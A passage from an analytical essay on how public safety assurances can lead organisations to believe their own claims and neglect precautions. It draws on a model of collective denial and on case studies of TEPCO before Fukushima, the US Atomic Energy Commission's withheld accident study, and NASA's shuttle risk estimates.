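|---|---|---|---|
| The heater is dangerous | Accept it | 0 | −2.5 |
| The heater is dangerous | Deny it | −9 | −8.5 |
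| The heater is dull | Accept it | 0 | 0.5 |
| The heater is dull | Deny it | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In general, when the others move from realism to denial, the advantage of denial over realism changes by

−s(1 − α)V,

where s is the weight of hope and dread, 1 − α is the share of the outcome that depends on the others, and V is the project's value to each person when the news is bad. If V is negative, so that carrying on does harm, denial is contagious. If V is positive, each person's denial makes realism more attractive to the rest.

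Bénabou's model does not include public assurances, but an assurance would increase the loss from a dangerous product by adding the cost of retracting it. Suppose each manager's loss from a dangerous heater would be 3 without an assurance. Each would then do better to accept the bad news whatever the others did. If the assurance raises the loss to 8, the group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Managers at two firms with the same heater and test results could therefore reach opposite views of its safety, and each group could be comfortable with its own view.

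Bénabou also finds that both realism and delusion spread downwards from leaders, whose mistakes affect their subordinates more than their subordinates' mistakes affect them. This must have limits, since NASA engineers estimated a much higher risk of losing a shuttle than managers did. A group may gain by protecting dissenters before any bad news arrives, but once its members are in denial, they have a reason to silence anyone who spoils their hopes. These results follow from assumptions about how people choose what to believe. The model shows that collective denial can arise among people who respond sensibly to their own hopes and fears, but not how often it does.

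### From the laboratory to the firm

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while a company may speak for a product for decades. The extra time could strengthen or weaken the effect. An executive who repeats an assurance at every investor meeting gets far more practice at defending it than any debater, but also has far more time to see evidence against it. The debating results give some reason to think that the effect outlasts a first encounter with opposing arguments, though they cover only an hour.

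The person who speaks for the heater is rarely the person who tests it, so self-persuasion should be strongest among executives and marketing staff and weaker among test engineers. Whether the engineers' view prevails depends partly on whom they report to. Christina Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied staff at an advertising agency and found that accountability could push them towards the decision style their own superiors favoured. The superiors of researchers and account managers liked numbers, while those of creative staff preferred empathy and personal judgement. By the same reasoning, an engineer who reports to a head of safety may think more critically when she has to justify herself, and one who reports to the head of sales may not.

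Specialists can also protect themselves by defining their jobs narrowly. *Management and Organizational Behaviour* (Martin, Archer and Brill, 2002), a paper commissioned for a Canadian public inquiry into contaminated drinking water, describes an airline check-in agent who refuses to help a stranded passenger rebook because her job is only to check people in. Defined that way, her job is one she can do perfectly. A returns clerk who sees his job as choosing damage codes has a similar excuse for not asking why the plastic is brown. This differs from self-persuasion, but it leaves one fewer person who might correct a mistaken executive.

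Written records should help, because a test result doesn't change when people start to remember it as better than it was. They help less if people chose the tests based on the same beliefs, as with the heater's 200-hour test. Rivals are a more independent check, since they gain from believing the worst about a competitor's product. But if every manufacturer has told the public that heaters are safe overnight, a rival that shows a competitor's heater is unsafe may cast doubt on its own heaters.

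If companies promote confident people faster, senior managers will be more optimistic than engineers even if speaking for the product has changed nobody's mind. A survey that found such a gap would not show whether promotion or speaking for the product caused it.

### What company documents could show

Dated risk estimates from the same people would show whether speaking for a product changes what they believe. If it does, a manager's private estimate of a hazard should fall after he becomes the product's public defender, and fall further than the estimates of colleagues who saw the same evidence but never had to defend the product. If the company merely promotes optimists, his estimate should have been low before he took the role. If he is lying or keeping quiet, his private messages should remain pessimistic while his public statements are reassuring.

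Investigators could also check test records, comparing the planned length of each test with its actual length, before and after the assurance. If staff have persuaded themselves that the assurance is true, they should tend afterward to end tests early when the first results are good and prolong them when the first results are bad, as Smith's participants did with the videos. Fear of a retraction could produce the same pattern, so investigators would also need to know what the people who stopped the tests privately expected to find.

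Personal choices can reveal those expectations better than memos written with lawyers in mind. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. On average, these managers neither sold in time nor bought cautiously, and some groups increased their exposure to housing, which suggests that many believed in the market they were selling. Equivalent evidence for a product would be whether executives kept their shares in the company or let their own families use the product.

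Bénabou's model also predicts that denial will cluster in teams whose members would all suffer from a colleague's mistake and cannot easily leave, and that it will change when the leadership does. If a team's estimates of an old hazard rise after a realistic new director arrives, without any new data, shared denial probably helped keep the earlier estimates low.

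## Precautions refused because they would imply danger: Japanese reactors before Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) left an unusually full record of why it turned down precautions. After the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, it published an analysis of why it had been poorly prepared, and its engineers later testified in court about their superiors' decisions.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power supply. A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and operators could no longer cool the reactors properly. The fuel in three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

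In June 2012 TEPCO concluded that its employees could not have imagined such a tsunami, in a report that critics called self-justification. The company explained the accident very differently in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), a root-cause analysis that looked for the reason behind each failure and then for the reason behind that. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, writes that the corporate affairs and planning departments fiercely opposed the analysis, because admitting that the accident was partly man-made could harm former executives who might face lawsuits. The admission deserves some trust because it went against the company's legal interest, but the new managers also had a reason to blame their predecessors and were reconstructing motives years after the event.

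### The promise of absolute safety

Supporters of nuclear power in Japan had to persuade a country that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned Japanese fishermen with radiation in 1954, more than 30 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) argues that the industry won acceptance by claiming that its plants were completely safe, and that companies and regulators eventually believed this themselves. They then avoided safety upgrades and accident drills, because either would have shown the public that the claim was false.

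Benedict was summarising an independent inquiry that a think tank, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, set up after the accident (Funabashi, 2026, *Foreword*). The inquiry defined the "absolute safety myth" as a belief system that rested on the interests of those who promoted nuclear power and in which society treated the risk of a nuclear disaster as taboo (quoted in Suzuki, *Creating the "shape of this country"*).

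TEPCO describes how its own staff spread the belief that its plants were safe. Its public relations policy started from the sensible idea that nuclear power is dangerous and the company must therefore control it. TEPCO wrote scripts so that all its staff would give the public the same answers. But it chose not to volunteer specific risks, so visitors mainly heard that a series of measures had made the plants safe. In 2001 Japan's utilities ran a campaign to bring a million people to nuclear plants, and TEPCO called on employees from other departments to help. After the accident, some of them told the company they regretted having said "absolutely safe". Employees who knew less about reactors seem to have given stronger assurances.

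TEPCO's managers had also seen what happened when the company lost the public's trust. In 2002 it admitted that it had covered up problems in its inspection records. Its president resigned, employees visited every household in the communities around its plants to apologise, and by April 2003 all its reactors were shut down. Concealment had caused this, rather than the discovery of a hazard, so managers could have concluded that they should disclose more. TEPCO did begin to announce every fault that occurred, however small, but it made no similar rule for dangers that had not yet caused an accident.

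### Why severe-accident measures stalled

A severe accident goes beyond what a plant's designers planned for and damages the reactor core. Operators can prepare by, for example, fitting vents to relieve pressure in the containment vessel around the reactor, or connecting neighbouring reactors so they can share emergency power. At the government's request, TEPCO made such preparations between 1994 and 2002 for accidents that begin inside a plant, for instance with a burst pipe. Its reactor safety staff expected outside events such as earthquakes and floods to do more harm, but nearly ten years later TEPCO had taken no notable measures against them.

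TEPCO had plenty of warnings about flooding. In 1991 seawater from a corroded pipe disabled an emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1999 a flood cut off power at the Blayais plant in France, and in 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at a plant in Madras. TEPCO studied the causes of the French flood and decided that its own defences already allowed for the worst waves and tides. It paid little attention to the more important lesson, that any flood could cut off all of a plant's power.

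Three of the reasons TEPCO gives for its reluctance concern what new measures would have implied. Admitting that it needed them would make it "very difficult to explain that current nuclear power stations were sufficiently safe". The admission might also help opponents who were suing to revoke a plant's establishment permit, the government's permission to build it, and might lead to a long shutdown. These reasons come close to showing that an assurance was to blame, since people held back a precaution because of what it would imply about plants they had already called safe. The worry about the lawsuit resembles the one that Rule 407 addresses in American negligence cases, where a repair can look like an admission of fault.

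The other utilities had similar fears. Their lobbying group, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, strongly opposed a government plan to make severe-accident measures compulsory. According to TEPCO, the federation feared the effect on a lawsuit over Shikoku Electric's Ikata plant and expected regulators to demand measures out of proportion to their benefit. It also saw no need to tell the public about the risks.

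The Japanese parliament's own inquiry, NAIIC, reached much the same conclusion from hearings and interviews with 1,167 people and from documents it had the legal power to demand. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes how the federation lobbied aggressively from 2010, when regulators began to favour compulsory rules. The utilities wanted to reduce the risk of lawsuits and avoid alterations that would interrupt the operation of existing reactors.

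In November 2010, TEPCO's committee on nuclear risks discussed severe accidents, but it listed the risk of having to prepare for one rather than the risk of the accident itself. In its scenario, regulators demanded costly equipment and changes to old reactors, and the lawsuit over the permit became a problem again. The company-wide risk committee accepted the scenario in February 2011, a month before the tsunami.

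NAIIC found that regulators were also reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, began to update its guidelines for protecting people near a plant during an accident. It worried that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would wonder why they needed more protection, and might then oppose a plan to use plutonium fuel. The commission's earlier assurances made a precaution awkward even though it did not sell electricity.

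### The tsunami estimate

TEPCO designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached on that coast in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method of estimating tsunami heights. TEPCO used it to increase the design height to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, and raised some of its pumps. The company assumed that no large tsunami would start directly off Fukushima, because none had been recorded there.

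Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion contradicted this assumption, concluding that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the ocean trench, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO realised that it might have to raise its design height, and left the matter to the engineering society, which was about to begin work on a more advanced method.

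In 2006 regulators told utilities to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. Around the end of 2007, TEPCO's small group of civil engineers specialising in tsunamis decided to use the government's assessment. In spring 2008 they calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea, and the engineers began to study breakwaters and a seawall.

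TEPCO discussed the 15.7-metre estimate internally that June and did not announce it. In 2003, the company had told regulators, but not residents, that faults under the sea near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant might be active, and one of them caused a damaging earthquake in 2007. To avoid withholding such information again, TEPCO then strengthened the role of an official who was supposed to look at risks as local people would. This official attended the discussions of the estimate but had no clear authority. According to TEPCO, managers feared that news of an uncertain risk would alarm local people and lead to its reactors running less of the time.

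On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the engineering society to study the government's assessment. TEPCO would keep its existing design height until the society answered. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, later testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Experts disagreed about the assessment, so there was a case for seeking a second opinion, but TEPCO took no temporary precautions while it waited.

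The referral also delayed other work. In July 2009 Sakai asked a colleague responsible for earthquake-proofing equipment to help plan for a tsunami. The colleague replied that he could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design for an unknown water level. The level was unknown because TEPCO had referred the question to the society and was still waiting for an answer. In August 2010 the employee coordinating the issue grew worried about the delay, and the company formed a working group on tsunami measures without waiting for the society's answer.

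By early 2011 the government was preparing a new edition of its assessment, which included evidence that huge tsunamis had hit the coast before. On 3 March TEPCO staff asked officials to change the wording so that nobody could misuse it. On 8 March, three days before the tsunami, the officials produced a draft which added that there was too little data to tell whether the earthquakes that caused such tsunamis recurred.

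TEPCO made the calculation but avoided treating the result as settled, which fits Essén and Alvesson's observation that managers who ignore warnings often go on seeking some information. There is less evidence that public assurances caused Muto's decision. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, told prosecutors that he thought it unrealistic to protect the plant against a 15.7-metre tsunami, and admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the figure. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, doubted that the academics' theory was firm enough to design for. Neither mentioned what TEPCO had told the public. Okuyama mainly blames the distance between the civil engineers and the reactor specialists, who held the senior posts and knew little about tsunamis. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court found former executives not criminally liable, ruling that they could not have predicted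 so large a tsunami.

According to Benedict, one manager warned that local people might start to ask questions if TEPCO spoiled the scenery with a higher seawall for the sake of safety. This is the most direct sign that managers considered the public's reaction, but it is a second-hand account of a single remark. The wish to reassure therefore explains TEPCO's silence about the estimate better than it explains the decision to wait.

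Meanwhile, TEPCO had published far more comforting numbers. They came from a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely a system is to fail, based on the probabilities of the component failures and other events that could lead to that failure. The assessment left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Okuyama compares it with the company's internal estimates.

| Event at Units 1 to 4 | Estimated frequency | Where the estimate appeared |
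|---|---|---|
| Containment fails, leaving out earthquakes and tsunamis | 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years | Public reports, 2002 and 2004 |
| Tsunami rises above the 10-metre ground | Slightly less than once in 100,000 years | Internal estimate, 2004 |
| Tsunami rises above the 10-metre ground | Once in tens of thousands of years | Internal graph, 2008 |
| Tsunami exceeds the design height | About once in 1,000 years | Internal graph, 2008 |

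Some of TEPCO's engineers assumed that a tsunami above ground level would cut off the power, and Okuyama puts the chance of core and containment damage in that case at close to 100 percent. On the 2004 estimate alone, the danger TEPCO had left out was several hundred times as likely as the one it published. TEPCO replied that methods for assessing tsunami risk were still under development. That was a fair reason not to publish a precise figure for tsunamis, but a poor reason to publish the reassuring figure without qualification.

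### How TEPCO ranked its hazards

TEPCO decided which work to do first using a risk map, a chart that ranks problems. One axis was avoiding long shutdowns, to keep up the capacity utilisation rate, the share of its possible output that a plant produces. A crack in the shroud, a steel structure inside the reactor, could close a plant for months, so TEPCO would spend tens of billions of yen on repairs that, by its own account, did not improve safety. It did not waterproof the rooms housing the batteries, which supply the instruments and controls when all other power has failed. Waterproofing them would not have raised the utilisation rate.

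Power connections between Units 1 to 4 and Units 5 and 6 were also a low priority, because an accident that required them seemed unlikely. On the day of the tsunami, the only emergency generator that kept working belonged to Unit 6. Better connections might not have helped, because the water destroyed the wiring at several other units.

TEPCO insists that all its former nuclear executives considered safety the top priority. They also assumed that the company had already achieved it. Years of telling the public that the plants were safe may have strengthened this belief. But a company that had made no public claims and simply wanted to sell more electricity could have come to believe the same thing.

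TEPCO also equipped new reactors better than old ones. From Unit 6 onwards, it gave each set of safety systems its own emergency power equipment, but it left the earlier units as they were. Its public safety assurances could explain the difference, because improving the design of a new reactor attracts less suspicion than altering one already running. TEPCO's simpler explanation is that its staff thought the old buildings had no suitable space and new buildings would cost too much.

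### Three inquiries and their explanations

The three main inquiries reported in 2012 and differed in how much weight they gave public assurances. The independent inquiry treated the belief in absolute safety as the underlying cause. That explanation is hard to test, because a belief held by a whole industry can explain almost anything the industry failed to do. Suzuki argues that a new version of the belief has formed since the accident, in which people assume that a plant is safe if it meets the current, stricter rules.

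NAIIC blamed the disaster on collusion between TEPCO, the government and regulators who had come to serve the industry. It said regulators and utilities had both insisted that "the safety of nuclear power is guaranteed", so they shared an interest in avoiding anything that might close a reactor or help a lawsuit. NAIIC's chairman also traced the disaster to Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority.

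According to Okuyama's summary, the government's inquiry criticised TEPCO for dividing its workforce into compartments and sharing information badly. These faults fit the court testimony about the tsunami group well, but a company can have them whatever it tells the public.

NAIIC and TEPCO both name fears of lawsuits and shutdowns, which makes each account more believable. But the accounts are not fully independent, because TEPCO's investigators could draw on NAIIC's report and a former NAIIC member sat on the committee that supervised their work.

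### Cost, workload, skill and reliance on regulators

TEPCO gave the fear of admitting danger as one cause among several. In explaining its passive response to the French flood, it also listed the cost of new measures and the extra work, without ranking the reasons. Elsewhere it added weak technical skills and too much reliance on regulators.

Cost is a good explanation for the missing seawall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen, but a poor one for the missing watertight doors. TEPCO had thought of them before the accident. In 2006 a trainee worked out which measures Unit 5 would need at various tsunami heights, and some of them still looked useful after the accident. Papers for a meeting with the company's president in February 2008 mentioned better waterproofing, tighter seals on doors and spare parts for pump motors.

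The promise of absolute safety helps to explain why cheap measures got so little attention. TEPCO writes that its staff assumed only complete containment of a tsunami would convince local people and regulators. Installing watertight doors would have implied that water might reach the buildings, which contradicted the promise, while a high enough seawall would have let the company keep saying the plant was safe. TEPCO therefore concentrated on a project it thought it could not afford and neglected cheaper ones that might have prevented the worst of the accident.

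Some of the extra work that burdened TEPCO's staff came from the company's effort to win back trust after the 2002 scandal. TEPCO wrote thick manuals and put every fault through the same procedure, even when the fault mattered little to safety. This made the company look more careful but left its staff less time to consider rare but disastrous events.

Lack of skill alone, without the influence of public assurances, explains one important failure. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare to cool their reactors even if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. TEPCO employees visited American plants but did not notice the new measures, so the company did not know about them and could not have refused them. Both TEPCO and NAIIC believe that the measures might have made the accident less serious. NAIIC also blames Japan's Nuclear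 and Industrial Safety Agency, the main regulator, for not passing them on.

TEPCO's reliance on regulators is harder to separate from the other causes. The company tended to think that meeting the rules was enough, but it had used the federation to help keep them weak. NAIIC found that the agency had told utilities they didn't need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for not doing so.

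### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant suggests that public assurances alone were not enough to prevent precautions. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its three reactors shut down safely, mainly because the plant stood almost 15 metres above the sea. Kobayashi (2026), in *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, also calls the response there "a victory for information sharing and logistics".

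Tohoku Electric worked in the same industry and amid the same public claims of safety, so those claims did not make every utility careless about tsunamis. However, the company chose the height of its Onagawa site before it built the plant, when a cautious decision contradicted nothing it had told the neighbours and would make later assurances easier to defend. Great tsunamis had also struck the coast near Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, while TEPCO knew of no large tsunami that had started off Fukushima. Onagawa is therefore stronger evidence against blaming Japanese culture as a whole than against the idea that safety assurances discourage later precautions.

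The Tokai Daini plant is a better test because its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, added precautions while the plant was already operating. On 23 July 2008, Takao told staff from several nuclear organisations, including Japan Atomic Power and Tohoku Electric, that TEPCO was considering the government's tsunami assessment. Eight days later, Muto put the matter off. That December, Japan Atomic Power approved waterproof doors and barriers for its buildings, and it finished the work at Tokai Daini by the end of September 2009 for 33 million yen. According to Okuyama, another utility bought a spare motor for its seawater pumps in 2008.

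Japan Atomic Power's doors suggest that a utility could take cheap precautions without giving up the claim that its plants were safe. If safety assurances held TEPCO back, they must have influenced it more than they influenced Japan Atomic Power, which is possible. The 2002 scandal and the 2007 earthquake had both cut TEPCO's output, and it would have had to explain a possible wave more than five metres above the ground on which four of its reactors stood. Japan Atomic Power could perhaps present its doors as routine extra protection. Its internal papers from 2008 could help settle this. If its managers worried about how the doors would look but fitted them anyway, the industry's assurances were an obstacle that a determined company could overcome. If nobody raised the matter, TEPCO's fears probably came more from its own recent history than from the industry's assurances.

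## Risk estimates dropped or replaced: NASA and the US Atomic Energy Commission

TEPCO kept its tsunami estimate private and published a lower figure that left tsunamis out. Two American agencies also had risk estimates they did not like. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shelved a study of reactor accidents. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), by some accounts, stopped calculating the overall risk of its missions. By the 1980s, NASA managers were using a risk figure for the space shuttle that was a thousand times lower than the agency's engineers had estimated.

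### How a probabilistic risk assessment is built

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident and work out what else would have to go wrong. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the reactor overheats once in 100,000 years.

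Now suppose both pumps draw power from the same cable, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of losing both pumps rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, and the reactor overheats about once in 9,000 years. An analyst who forgets the cable will make the reactor look 11 times safer than it is, even if she has measured the pumps' failure rates perfectly.

Engineers draw such combinations as a fault tree, a diagram that Bell Labs developed for American missiles in 1962 (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). A full assessment adds up the results for many chains of failures, but it can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) therefore advise scepticism about very low risk estimates. They also note that analysts put less effort into a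 model once its answer seems good enough to make a convincing case for safety. An organisation that has already vouched for its product may therefore stop work on a low risk estimate sooner than on a high one.

### The Apollo estimate

Harry Jones (2021) reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a risk assessment for the Apollo moon programme put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment. Jones, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, blames this decision for the later loss of two space shuttles. He argues that because nobody had calculated the risk, the shuttle's designers left out a crew escape system and put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them.

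If the story is accurate, NASA gave up a whole type of study because of how people might react to one result, but the evidence is thin. Jones cites no document from the 1960s for the estimate or the administrator's reaction. He takes both quotations from Bell and Esch's *The Space Shuttle* (1989), a magazine article published twenty years after the first moon landing. A guide to risk assessment that NASA published in 2002 introduces a similar story with the words "Legend has it". In that version, the disappointing result itself discouraged NASA, and there is no mention of the administrator or the public. Jones also quotes a book from 2000 that gives the prediction as 30 astronauts dead for every 3 who came home, a survival rate of about 9 percent. This may be a separate estimate or the same one changed by retelling.

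NASA also had a technical reason to distrust the number. Apollo crews landed on the moon in six of seven attempts, and none died in space. If each attempt had had a 5 percent chance of success, the odds of doing that well would have been about one in ten million. The estimate may have been more reasonable when analysts made it, since NASA made the spacecraft much safer after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. Jones reports that Apollo's head of reliability and safety thought careful design reduced risk and statistics were worthless. NASA relied instead on listing the ways each part could fail and what would follow, a method that finds weak parts but gives no overall probability. An administrator who shared that view could have stopped the calculations without considering the public.

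NASA has since continued crewed spaceflight after such numbers were published. The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005) appeared on the day the shuttle returned to flight after its second fatal accident. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general, quoted in *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, gave 1 in 30 as the agency's limit for the chance of losing a crew on Artemis, its current moon programme. An administrator in the 1960s might still have had more to fear from publishing such a number, because NASA had not yet landed a crew on the moon.

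### The accident study the AEC did not publish

The AEC's records show much more clearly what officials were afraid of. The commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Walker (1992) had complete access to its papers for *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the agency that took over the commission's regulatory work.

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. In their report, WASH-740, they guessed that the chance of a major accident was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Unlike the Japanese utilities, American supporters of nuclear power often admitted publicly that a catastrophe was possible, but they assured people that it was very unlikely.

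In 1964 the AEC promised Congress an update, partly to help Congress decide whether the government should keep insuring nuclear plants. Some officials expected better news because safety equipment had improved. But reactors had also grown larger and contained more radioactive material. Brookhaven's scientists calculated that if the safety systems failed and the containment broke open, an accident could cause as many as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

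At its first meeting, in August 1964, the committee overseeing the update agreed that the report must avoid excessive pessimism, which could make it hard to win public acceptance of nuclear energy, but must also avoid looking like a whitewash. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that developed civilian reactors, warned that opponents such as the coal lobby would ignore any statement that the worst accident was improbable. He suggested studying less extreme accidents instead.

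A mild estimate would also have caused trouble, because it would have suggested that the industry no longer needed government insurance. John Palfrey, one of the commissioners, noticed that the AEC was contradicting itself. It was considering reactors in cities, which implied that the risk was "small enough to impose on large populations", while arguing that the risk was too large for the companies that built and ran the reactors.

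A reliable probability might have made the casualty figures less frightening, but nobody could supply one. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, was 95 percent confident that the annual chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor. That limit mostly reflected a lack of operating experience. American reactors had run for 1,500 reactor-years. If the true annual chance were 1 in 500, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time, since (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A second estimate, based largely on judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in 10 million billion. Wellock writes that the regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

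The AEC therefore had a technical reason for not publishing a probability, but this doesn't explain why it then kept the study secret. The AEC had consulted representatives of the nuclear industry, who urged it to withhold the results. In June 1965 it told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report, but gave no figures. One commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. Palfrey had argued for publishing it, but that August he told an opponent of nuclear power that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

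The AEC did not necessarily neglect the hazard by hiding the study. Walker believes the unpublished drafts contained no vital insights for engineers, and the AEC's safety experts became more worried about large reactors in the following years. The effect on research is clearer in the AEC's next attempt. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. James Ramey, a commissioner who remembered the earlier episode, quipped that he was against the study if it showed even one death. He did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of an accident before convincingly estimating its probability, and the commission at first restricted the study accordingly.

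In May 1973 Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. By then the AEC also knew that the old casualty figures were about to become public. Ramey gave way, and the commission approved the full study, partly because it expected a reassuring answer.

The AEC had wanted a study that would reassure the public, and the results were not quite what it expected. The draft published in 1974 concluded that most accidents would have limited consequences, but put the chance of an accident at 1 in 17,000. Much of the danger came from small pipe breaks, human error and failures with a common cause, like the shared cable in the example above. Regulators had concentrated on larger and more dramatic failures, and the study showed the AEC's own staff that this focus was misplaced.

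### Two estimates for the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the solid-fuel booster rockets, had failed in unusually cold weather. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential inquiry, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), collects risk estimates from people at different levels of the programme.

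| What might fail | Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shuttle | Working engineers | Roughly 1 in 100 |
| Whole shuttle | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| One solid-fuel rocket | Record of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights | About 1 in 25 |
| One solid-fuel rocket | The same record, allowing for early design errors | Perhaps 1 in 50 |
| Main engines | Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
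| Main engines | NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Main engines | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Main engines | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate of a solid-fuel rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle needed two of these rockets to work, which roughly doubled the risk. He pointed out that at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

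The shuttle's safe record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. It had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, it would have had a 79 percent chance of completing them all safely. After the accident, NASA resumed probabilistic risk assessment and arrived at roughly 1 in 100, according to Jones. Over the whole program, the shuttle lost 2 of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The earliest flights were probably riskier than average, because new launch vehicles tend to have faults that engineers find and fix only after flying them, as Youngblood and Dezfuli explain.

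NASA had explained its low estimate of the risk of failure in February 1985, in a document for the safety analysis of launches carrying plutonium as a power source. Officials dismissed the record of earlier rockets because those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

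Jones, again relying on Bell and Esch, describes an earlier study for the same kind of launch. The study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had disregarded its own data, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. NASA thus replaced an unwelcome estimate with a more favorable one in a document that would inform the decision on whether it could launch.

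### Changing what counts as a failure

NASA also became less strict about the evidence it required before a flight. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings, once to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that if ordinary traffic cracked a beam in a new bridge a third of the way through, the bridge would have no safety factor, even though it had not collapsed.

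He found the same thing in the main engines. NASA's original rule let a part fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in one of the shuttle's pumps cracked, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the shortest running time after which a crack had been found. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. By that definition no blade had ever failed, and cracks became a maintenance problem instead of a danger to the flight. Feynman accepted that this might be right, but doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow slowly enough.

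Feynman blamed the launch schedule for the weaker criteria, because engineers could not solve problems fast enough to meet the original ones. He suggested two explanations for management's figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of "perfection and success" to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Both could be true, since the experiments on persuasion suggest that people who need to convince others become more confident themselves. The 1985 document fits either explanation. Feynman presents no evidence that a manager rejected a higher estimate because of what NASA had told Congress.

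A separate group tested the shuttle's software as if they were a suspicious customer, and treated any error as very serious. Feynman judged this work to be of the highest quality and saw no sign of slipping standards. The software group worked for the same agency, which gave its funders the same assurances, so those assurances did not weaken safety work everywhere. They may have done less harm where testers had the job of finding faults and a clear definition of a fault. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting the software tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

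### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan developed her idea of the normalization of deviance while studying the Challenger accident. She first suspected that NASA's managers had broken the rules under pressure, but concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." As Jones summarises her research, engineers and managers examined the damaged O-rings after each flight, recorded what they found and formally classified the problem as an acceptable risk. They made a formal assessment before waiving a launch restriction. Each safe flight made the damage seem more normal.

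Her account explains the O-ring decisions better than a cover-up does, because the people who accepted the damage recorded it and kept defending their reasoning after the accident. Her account also shows how reports passing through the many levels and separate offices of a large organisation could stop conveying how serious a problem was, without anyone hiding it.

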